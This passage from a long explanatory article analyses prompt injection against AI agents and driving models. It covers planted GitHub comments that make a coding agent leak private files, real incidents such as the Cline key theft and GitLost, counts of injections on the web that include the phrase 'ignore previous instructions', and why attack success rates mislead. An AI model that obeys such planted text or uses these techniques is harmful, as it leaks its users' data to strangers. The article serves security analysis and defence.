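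Plain text had low success rates, but some more elaborate attacks worked more often. When the researchers reworded the misleading text with standard prompt-injection tricks, the average success rate for GPT-4o rose from about 8% to 29%. They also used the internals of the Qwen model to calculate faint pixel changes, which worked on Qwen up to 94% of the time. The altered images rarely worked on other models, with success rates of at most 14% on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o.

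The defence splits the work into three calls to the model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares the list with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, and labels what it finds as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, which follows the sign if the label is "helpful" and the user if it is "misleading".

Neither added step was enough alone. When Gemini only had to list the text before planning, it followed misleading text 36% of the time, up from 5.5%. With only the judging step, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful text. Using both steps gave the results in the table, which are very good for every model except DeepSeek. A simple filter that Chang and colleagues tried on GPT-4o blocked all the misleading text, but also all the helpful text.

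The defence is much weaker against the pixel changes, where 34% to 56% of attacks on Qwen still succeeded. It also takes three model calls instead of one, which matters in a moving car. Perhaps more seriously, the judging step still has no information about who wrote the sign. It checks whether the text is plausible in the scene, so an attacker's ordinary-looking "Road Closed" sign might well get through. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that official-sounding wording could get more trust than it deserves.

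Where possible, it would be better to check directly who issued an instruction. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker can accept commands only from household members, because there are few enough for it to recognize them all. A car on a public street has no list of everyone who may instruct it, because the next valid instruction may come from a road worker it has never encountered, holding a sign written that morning.

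### How close the tests are to deployed vehicles

None of the three studies attacked a production car. Chang and colleagues give only two demonstrations on driving, both with edited street photographs. In one, an unprotected model obeyed a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT", and in the other it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The defence corrected both errors. The other two teams used still images, simulators and small vehicles at low speed, with general-purpose models not specially trained for driving.

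Part of the reason is that most driving systems of this type are commercial and closed, as Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *RoboDriveVLM*, so they rebuilt two from published descriptions to test them. Most of the models in the sign studies are also old by now, and results for one model are a poor guide to another. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found in *Reading Between the Pixels* that vulnerability to text in images varies substantially between models.

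Waymo's design should offer more protection against hostile signs than the test systems do. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes two components that work side by side. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects, and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the cameras. Waymo (2026) says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, and that its own gives the driving software high-level "hints". A hostile sign could therefore produce a bad hint, but the lidar would still detect the pedestrians on the crossing. The damage would depend on how much weight the rest of the system gives the hint.

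According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are combining more of the system into networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, an approach that Waymo says can't meet its safety bar on its own. Whether such a network would follow written commands depends on its training. If it did, there might be no separate component to override it.

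A model can plan a car's path without controlling its destination. In EMMA, a Waymo research model that predicts the path from camera images, high-level commands such as "turn left" come from a separate router. A misleading sign might cause EMMA to send the car down the wrong street, but the router would still have the passenger's destination and could plan a new route there.

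## How text read by a software agent becomes an instruction

Most software agents have no equivalent of EMMA's router, which keeps the destination separate from whatever the system reads on the way. The user's request reaches the model as text, in the same input as every page, email and comment the agent reads afterwards. A stranger who words a comment well enough can add another task to the request or replace it.

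### A bug fix that leaks a file

Suppose a small company keeps the code for a calendar app in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue", and anyone with an account can comment on it. The company also has a private repository with its billing code and customer records. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix a crash that a user reported in an issue. The agent acts through the developer's GitHub account using an access token, a digital key that gives it access to both repositories.

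The work goes as follows:

1. The program around the model puts together the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the developer's request. The model replies with a call to the tool that fetches issues.
2. The program adds the whole thread to the model's input. It contains the original report, a comment from someone with the same crash, and a comment from a stranger. The stranger writes that the crash comes from a mismatch with the billing settings, and that whoever fixes it should include a copy of those settings for comparison.
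3. The model writes a call to open the settings file in the private repository. GitHub checks the access token, finds it valid and returns the file.
4. The model finds the real cause of the crash, corrects the code and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review. The pull request is public, and it includes the billing settings.

The stranger can now read the file like anyone else, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. The developer gets a working fix and may not notice anything went wrong.

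The example closely follows a real demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company, planted an issue in the public repository of a Pac-Man game. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and used a pull request to publish the owner's salary, plans to move to South America and private project names. Simon Willison's post, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the planted text. It could pass for a favour from a fan, who praises the project, regrets that the owner isn't better known, and proposes to fix that by reading the documentation in all the owner's repositories.

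By default, the desktop app in this demonstration asked the user to confirm each action. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. All the tools worked as their makers intended, so GitHub could not have solved the problem by patching its server.

### One sequence for orders and data

By the time the calendar agent decides to open the private file, the model's input has five main parts.

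| Part of the input | Who wrote it | Could a stranger have written some of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's operator | No |
| Tool descriptions | The makers of the tools | Sometimes |
| Request to fix the crash | The developer | No |
| Issue and comments | Members of the public | Yes |
| Code of the calendar app | The company and outside contributors | Yes |

The program that assembles the input knows where each part came from. The model, however, works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. (They have nothing to do with access tokens.) Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

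P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The formula has no term for who wrote x₁ or x₂. For the model to take the source of the text into account, the program has to add that information to the sequence as more tokens.

AI developers put markers around the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results from tools, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. This helps, but the markers only shift the probabilities of what the model writes next, as does all the other text in the sequence. A stranger's comment can make a call to open the billing settings more likely. If it becomes likely enough, the model writes the call, and the program carries it out with the developer's access token.

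Older computer systems had a similar problem and mostly solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a carelessly built website runs it. The website can prevent this by sending its own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database stores any hostile text as a surname instead of running it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same remedy for language models, writing that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

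Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives an even older example. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could command the equipment by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. That separation was possible because a telephone switch can connect a conversation without understanding it. A coding agent, however, can't fix a bug unless it lets the bug report affect what it does.

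David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who has less. For example, a stranger who can't open a private repository might trick an agent into opening it for them. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model could do the worst that the model's tools allow.

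In the worst case, hostile text could do serious harm through the calendar agent. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software projects, points out that these agents often combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The calendar agent gets all three from one access token and one public thread.

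### Where planted text gets in

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly worried about users attacking the chatbot they were typing to. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind, in which the user is the victim. They showed that invisible text on a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat when someone opened the chatbot beside that page. They compared processing such text to running arbitrary code.

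Greshake and colleagues also found that an attacker might only have to state a goal. In their tests, the model sometimes filled in the rest itself, for example by running further searches for evidence to support a planted claim. Most of the entry points they described are still in use, and newer agents have added more:

- Web pages can contain text that browsers never display. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.
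- Emails can come from anyone who knows the address. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that another company, Barracuda, found messages aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.
- Code includes comments, documentation and setup files, and much of it comes from outside packages that the developer has never read.
- Tool descriptions are the texts that explain to a model what each tool does. Whoever maintains an outside tool can write a misleading one.
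- Stored memory is what an agent saves from one session for use in the next. If it saves a planted instruction, the attack continues after the original page has gone.
- Messages from other agents can pass on whatever those agents have read.

The last two allow an attack to spread. Greshake and colleagues described a planted message that spreads like a computer worm, though it is ordinary writing. An email assistant reads the message and sends copies to the user's contacts, whose assistants do the same.

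Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. The hostile text can also arrive inside an image, or in stages, with a short instruction that sends the agent to fetch a longer one, so checking only one entry point leaves the others open.

### Instructions that the user wants followed

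Much ordinary work consists of following instructions that someone other than the user or the operator wrote, so an agent can't do that work if it takes orders only from those two and never obeys anything it reads.

An agent fixing a bug in a calendar app has to follow some of the instructions it reads. The original bug report might include steps such as "set the time zone to Tokyo, then open next month", which the agent has to follow to see the crash. The project's setup file lists the commands that install the app. When one of these fails, the error message may include a suggested command, and running it is usually right. A rule against following instructions found in text would be even less useful for a customer service agent, whose task might be to act on a customer's email asking for a new delivery address.

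Some files exist only to instruct agents. Developers put a file named AGENTS.md in a repository to explain how to build and test the code, and coding agents routinely read it. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports that attackers exploited this practice. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes another attack, in which an issue title imitated the kind of error message developers see every week, reporting a tool failure and naming a package to install before continuing.

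Chang and colleagues found the same difficulty with signs in images. The models that best resisted hostile text also ignored nearly all the helpful text. An agent needs a narrower rule, perhaps to follow an instruction only if it serves the user's request and its author has the standing to give it. The instruction to set the time zone to Tokyo easily passes this test. The instruction to copy the billing settings into a public pull request should fail, but the stranger gave a technical reason for it, and calendar apps do sometimes crash because of another system's settings. The agent has to understand the bug to judge that reason, and it doesn't yet understand the bug when it reads the comment.

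### False information

Planted text can also do harm without containing an instruction. Suppose the stranger writes only that the crash began with version 3 of a date library and that version 2 works well. The agent, still trying to do what the developer asked, then installs version 2, which has a known security hole.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the text would still work on a reader who ignored instructions from strangers. The request to copy the billing settings would fail, but the claim about the date library would still work and might fool a human programmer too. The forged GPS signals that sent simulated cars off the road are like the claim about the date library, because they gave the cars a false position without changing their goal.

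If a perfect defence against injection let a model separate orders from data without error, the billing settings would be safe, but the model would still add the date library. Catching the false claim about the library requires other evidence, such as its published list of known faults.

Many real texts combine commands with claims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes a template found on 540 pages that orders AI systems to disregard previous instructions, calls the page the authoritative source on its subject, and tells them to trust no other. Obeying these orders makes the claim harder for an agent to check. An injected command can also mislead a user, as when an agent obeys an instruction to slant a summary and the user believes the result.

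### Observation without authentication

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give a more general account of the problem in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, which Schneier posted on his blog, Schneier on Security, in October 2025. An agent repeats the same cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force Colonel John Boyd described in the OODA loop, a model of decision-making he developed for fighter pilots.

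Physics gave Boyd's pilots some protection, because an enemy had to build a stealthy aircraft or jam the signal to falsify what they saw on radar. But anyone can write anything, and an agent that searches the web brings its adversaries' writing into the loop every time it searches. It can't stop searching, because the material it finds is also what makes it useful.

Schneier and Raghavan's central claim is that an agent's observations lack "authentication and integrity". Authentication would establish who wrote a text, and integrity that nobody had tampered with it. They also argue that the usual repairs fail. If developers mark off untrusted text with special characters, attackers can type the same characters. If models rank instructions by authority, attackers can claim a high rank. If a second model checks the first, attackers can target that model too. Eliminating models' factual errors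 would not help either, because a model can understand a hostile text correctly and still act on it.

Some products lack authentication. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant required a click before starting certain built-in tasks, such as reading email, but did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code.

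In the calendar example, though, the main problem was the lack of a rule limiting what the agent could do in response to the stranger's comment, not authentication. GitHub records which account posted the comment and displays the name beside it. The agent's program could have passed that name on, but this would have helped only if a rule used the name to restrict the agent's actions.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that builders can have any two of fast, smart and secure, and that prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models. This seems right for the models alone, and David C independently comes close to the same conclusion, but it is less convincing for whole systems. A reader commenting under the essay objected, roughly, that shops and hospitals are fairly reliable although they consist of unreliable people. They use procedures to achieve this, and an agent's operator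 can likewise put controls around a model.

### How this differs from a street

The text agents read has no fixed vocabulary like that of road signs. While searching the web, Google found a page with text meant to lure AI systems to a second page, which sends them an endless stream of words. It would be hard to write a list of commands in advance that included this one.

A false road sign also doesn't change the purpose of the trip. The calendar agent's purpose, however, is a sentence near the top of the model's input, and only the model's training keeps the model following it. The stranger's comment added another purpose, and a different comment could have replaced the bug fix altogether.

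A comment in a popular project's issue thread can affect every agent that reads the thread, and a setup file planted in a package is included in every copy. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and requires almost no knowledge of the model. Danger, cameras and the need to be there in person keep most people from tampering with road signs, but they do little to deter prompt injection.

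Operators of agents have some advantages over carmakers. They can choose which sites an agent opens, whereas a carmaker can't close a street on the chance that someone is holding a sign there. Operators can also keep a copy of everything the agent read and run the same task again to see what went wrong.

### Two cases from 2026

The best-documented case outside a laboratory involved Cline, a company whose coding agent is downloaded around 90,000 times a week from the software registry npm. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company set up an agent built on Claude in December 2025 to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that analysed it could run commands.

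The sorting agent would have looked fairly safe from a list of its permissions, because it had few and could read the code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions of Cline, so someone who took over the agent could use that storage to work towards the publishing keys.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its keys, the company deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the surviving key to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. The altered version remained available for about eight hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that this unknown person reportedly got the key through prompt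 injection. Cline considers the added program harmless, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have used the same key to send those users something much worse.

The second case, a test by researchers, closely resembles the calendar example. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a weakness in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that uses AI to automate work on repositories. SiliconANGLE's *'GitLost' vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker could extract private data by posting one issue in a public repository. Noma wrote its issue as a request from a vice-president of sales and included a question about a private file among other items. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly.

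According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, GitHub had safeguards against this attack, but adding one word to the issue bypassed them. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, said an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait. About 13 months earlier, Invariant Labs had published almost the same attack against a different GitHub product.

### How common planted text is

The best count so far comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection, and the researchers removed them through a partly manual review. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the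 sample.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the texts on their own sites, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar contributions by users. To learn what the texts were for, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 more from two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. Some texts had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Number of texts |
|---|---|
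| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these planted instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. A site owner who hides a line forbidding AI systems to reuse a profile is planting an instruction, but many people would side with the owner. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the texts, and the most common is a demand for random numbers.

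Google got similar results from the same public archive in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to improve search rankings and harmless guidance for AI summaries, plus a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint were somewhat more worried, because they saw the same templates on multiple sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. By August, criminals were developing tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

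These counts probably miss the more skilful attacks, because a search for stock phrases won't find text that avoids them. It might well have missed the fan's favour in the Pac-Man repository. The archive also leaves out email, private documents and most social media. Even with a complete count, a rate per page would be a poor guide to the calendar agent's risk, because attackers don't place text at random. Someone who wants that company's customer records needs only one comment in the thread its agent is about to read.

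## Why attack success rates cannot be read like crash rates

AI companies report an agent's resistance to prompt injection as the percentage of attempted attacks that succeed, for example 8% or 0.1%. Multiplying this percentage by the number of tasks to predict how often attacks will succeed can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of thousands, because attackers decide which attacks to use, how often and against whom. A similar calculation with crash rates predicts crashes fairly well.

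### What a clean driving record establishes

Suppose the driverless truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre makes n trips without a failure. If every trip has the same chance p of a failure, and the trips are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The truck's operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate still possible is the solution of

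(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. After 3,000 clean trips, the operator can be fairly confident that the truck fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips.

Driving the route samples fog, potholes and bad drivers in the proportions that occur there, so the operator doesn't need a list of hazards to estimate the crash rate. Those proportions have to stay the same, and the operating domain helps by keeping the truck on the same roads in daylight. The driving software has to stay the same too, so strictly the count should start again with each new version.

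### When an attacker chooses the conditions

Let a stand for one type of hazard or attack. Then q(a) is the share of encounters that belong to this type, and p(a) is the chance that the system fails when it meets one. The average failure rate is the sum over all types:

Σ q(a) p(a)

On the road, q depends on the climate, the traffic and the road surface, none of which shifts towards the conditions the truck handles worst. An attacker can change q, and has an incentive to shift it towards the attack with the highest p. The overall success rate is an average of p weighted by q, so it can't exceed the highest p(a), and an attacker reaches that maximum by using only that attack.

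An agent might face 100 types of attack, resist 99 of them completely, and fail against the last one half the time. A tester who uses all the types equally often would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, but an attacker who has found the weak type would succeed 50% of the time.

A test in which no attack succeeds can hide this. If the tester runs 300 attacks and picks each one's type at random, there is a 22% chance that none succeeds. The tester would then correctly conclude, by the rule of three, that the average success rate is below 1%. But the average over 100 types is only 1% when one type works every time and the rest never do.

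More trials would expose the weak type in this example because it is on the tester's list, but not an attack the tester hasn't thought of. The truck's operator is better off because hazards that nobody listed still occur on the route at their natural rate.

An attacker also has to search for a type of attack that works. Someone who tries types at random against this agent needs 200 attempts on average to get the first success, and after that half of the attempts work. The attacker can often install the same agent at home and make the first 200 attempts on that copy instead of on the victim's.

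### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 9.6% chance and a hundred give 63%. Real attempts often don't fit the formula, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that attacks on it succeed 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with "unbounded attempts". Both percentages are in the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, but the second is for 200 attempts. They apply to "computer use", in which the agent operates a screen as a person would, with Anthropic's safeguards on and the model reasoning at length before it acts.

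If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after nine attempts, and the chance that all of the first 200 failed would be about 1 in 17 million. Yet in half of the test scenarios every attempt failed, so the attempts can't have been independent with the same 8% chance in every scenario.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, and a later test of the same kind had 14 scenarios, so 50% is probably 7 of 14. If attacks succeeded on 16% of attempts in each of seven scenarios and never in the other seven, the average success rate would be 8%, and the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could not exceed 50%. Other splits would also fit, but in all of them a failed attempt is a sign that the scenario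 is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too.

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios without safeguards and 50% with them. The safeguards presumably don't help attackers, and the gap is probably a single scenario. The 50% is also the highest rate that one attacking program reached, and a better program might succeed in more scenarios.

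manveerc goes on to use the 8% as a crash rate, estimating that an agent with 50 tasks a day involving untrusted content would be compromised about four times daily. This would be right if all 50 tasks contained an attack as good as the ones in the test. Khodayari and colleagues, however, found planted instructions on only about 8 web pages per million. An agent that read 50 random pages a day and obeyed 8% of the injections would be hijacked about once in 86 years. The two estimates use the same success rate and differ by a factor of 125,000. For a company with something worth stealing, neither is likely to be close.

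### Fixed tests and public contests

AgentDojo, an early public benchmark for prompt injection, consists of 97 everyday agent tasks into which testers plant hostile text. The benchmark has become easy for models to pass when testers use ready-made attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which such attacks succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts against specially trained versions of two small models.

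Companies differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks in one setting. Google published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo.

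Public contests attract more inventive attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs competitions to hijack agents and turns the successful attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic used a version with 1,804 attacks for the Claude Fable 5.1 system card in September 2026. Gray Swan had selected these attacks because they tended to work on more than one model. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

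| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The formula for repeated attempts is more accurate here than it was for Sonnet 4.6. From a success rate of 0.4% on one attempt, it predicts 5.8% after 15, a little above the measured 4.8%.

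Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Between the two results, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. It also changed which filters were running, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

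Gray Swan's contestants tailor their attacks to particular models, and those models later do worse on the benchmark. To compare models fairly, Anthropic reports only those that contestants did not target. Every rate in the table therefore comes from attacks that people developed against other models, whereas a real attacker who wanted to hijack Opus 5 would practise on Opus 5.

For OpenAI's models the published percentages are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that GPT-6 Astra fails against 8.5% of indirect injections and Opus 5 against 4.8%. The second figure matches Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the 8.5% may also be a 15-attempt rate. If it is, and the attempts are roughly independent, the rate for one attempt would be about 0.6%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026)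 implies a 2.87% failure rate for another OpenAI model. These percentages don't establish that Sol is three times as resistant as Astra, because they may allow different numbers of attempts.

### Attackers that adapt

A benchmark replays old attacks, so it is a poor substitute for an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that strong adaptive attacks get past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. Anthropic cites this work in warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security".

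Anthropic's tests show how large the effect can be. For coding agents, the company uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results on the same scenarios for this attacker and for a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives results for the models with reasoning on and without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection.

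| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios breached | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

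The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90% because somebody trained a better attacker. Opus 5 also fell from second-best to worst in the ranking. A buyer who chose it over Fable 5.1 for its resistance to the earlier attacker would have picked the product that was weaker against the stronger attacker.

The earlier attacker's results also show how much scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attempt independently had a 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario should breach nearly all 40 scenarios, but the earlier attacker breached 27 against Opus 5. The stronger attacker breached the other 13, so their difficulty depended on the attacker.

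When a request looks like hacking, a filter sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the Fable rows include some of that model's replies. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through these replies. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. By the rule of three, its own failure rate would be below about 0.11%. But this bound only covers an attacker who practised on earlier models and requests that the filter left to Fable 5.1, which may have been easier to resist.

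One of Anthropic's safeguards inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. With this safeguard on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still breached all 40 scenarios. Someone with 200 attempts and an 18% chance on each will probably succeed at least once.

Anthropic doesn't present the stronger test as a forecast, because Shade practises on the same scenarios that Anthropic uses for scoring, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair point about an email assistant inside a company, for example. It is less reassuring for an agent that works on a public repository, like the one that fixed the calendar app, because a stranger can copy the repository, install the same agent and practise in private.

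### What happened to two zeros

In the February 2026 card, Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts per coding scenario against Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 when the models reasoned at length. Anthropic added that it was investing in stronger adversaries. manveerc argued that the setting explained the zero, because coding agents read structured text in which injections are easy to spot, while agents that use a screen see all sorts of content.

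Seven months later the results for the two settings had reversed. The stronger Shade breached every coding scenario against the newer Opus 5. In computer use, only 5 of 2,800 attempts (0.18%) succeeded against Opus 5, and 2 against Fable 5.1. It seems more likely that the February attacker was too weak than that newer models have become worse at resisting attacks in code. The new computer-use rates are far below Sonnet 4.6's 12% without safeguards, but a better attacker could still raise them, as happened in coding.

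The other zero comes from web browsing. After no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios, The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection there. In the September card, Anthropic reports results from a newer set of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of them without safeguards. With the full set of safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1.

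The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.7% for 0 successes in 110 scenarios. This bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones in the test. Professional testers built those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had no chance to revise them after seeing how the new safeguards stopped them. The result is good evidence that attacks made for the older model no longer work in Anthropic's browser products, but only weak evidence about an attacker who studies the current products.

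### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

The number of attacks in a test can also mislead. Developers often harden an agent by running an attacking program against it, keeping every attack that works and retraining the agent on the collection. In the November 2026 study that Zorz describes, having more attacks in the collection mostly made the training worse.

Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two such programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each program's working attacks, then tried three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The most successful one hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of 40 tasks and the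 RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11.

A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, and the researchers had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tested.

They attribute at least part of the result to repetition. Once an attacking program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use it everywhere. Both programs have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

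In terms of the earlier sum, each collection had thousands of samples from a few types of attack. Retraining lowers p(a) for those types but may leave it unchanged for the rest, which the next attacker will use. The rule of three fails for a similar reason. If an agent resists 7,000 rewordings of one trick, that is closer to one independent encounter than to 7,000, so an upper bound of 3/7,000 would not be valid.

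The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking program for finding a new technique. It was used to train the models that almost never gave way to ready-made attacks on AgentDojo. But when attackers could rewrite their text around 250 times, they exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't gained its resistance by giving up whenever something looked odd. An attack success rate alone can't show whether a model resists attacks by giving up, as with the signs in Chang and colleagues' tests.

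### What a low rate is worth

A low success rate for known attacks does indicate real protection for someone whom nobody is targeting. As long as most planted text on the web remains as crude and repetitive as Khodayari and colleagues found it, q is nearly fixed in practice, and an average over common attacks means roughly what it appears to mean. Large gaps between models on the same benchmark are also informative. A model that is hijacked 1% of the time after 15 attempts is very probably harder to hijack than one at 50%, though neither number predicts anything about a particular user.

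The rates apply to one version of one model, and versions are soon replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eight days later. A result for Fable 5.1 may not hold for Fable 5.2, just as the truck's clean record may not hold for new driving software.

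An operator who wants something closer to a crash rate could count confirmed hijackings per million tasks in real use. That rate would reflect both how often attackers try and how often they succeed. It would exclude unnoticed hijackings, and it would hold only until attackers changed their methods or began targeting the operator.

Low success rates make it hard to attack a single victim. Fable 5.1's rate in computer use is 0.07%, so an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts on average, and a person who receives 1,400 strange emails will probably notice. But if the attacker planted one text on a page that 10,000 agents read, about seven would obey it, assuming each had the same 0.07% rate and their responses were independent.

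Agents that run the same model don't respond independently, and an attacker who tests in private will publish only text that works. If 10,000 agents read a page containing that text and it succeeds half the time, the page hijacks about 5,000 of them.

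## Whether an autonomy level means anything when the environment can give instructions

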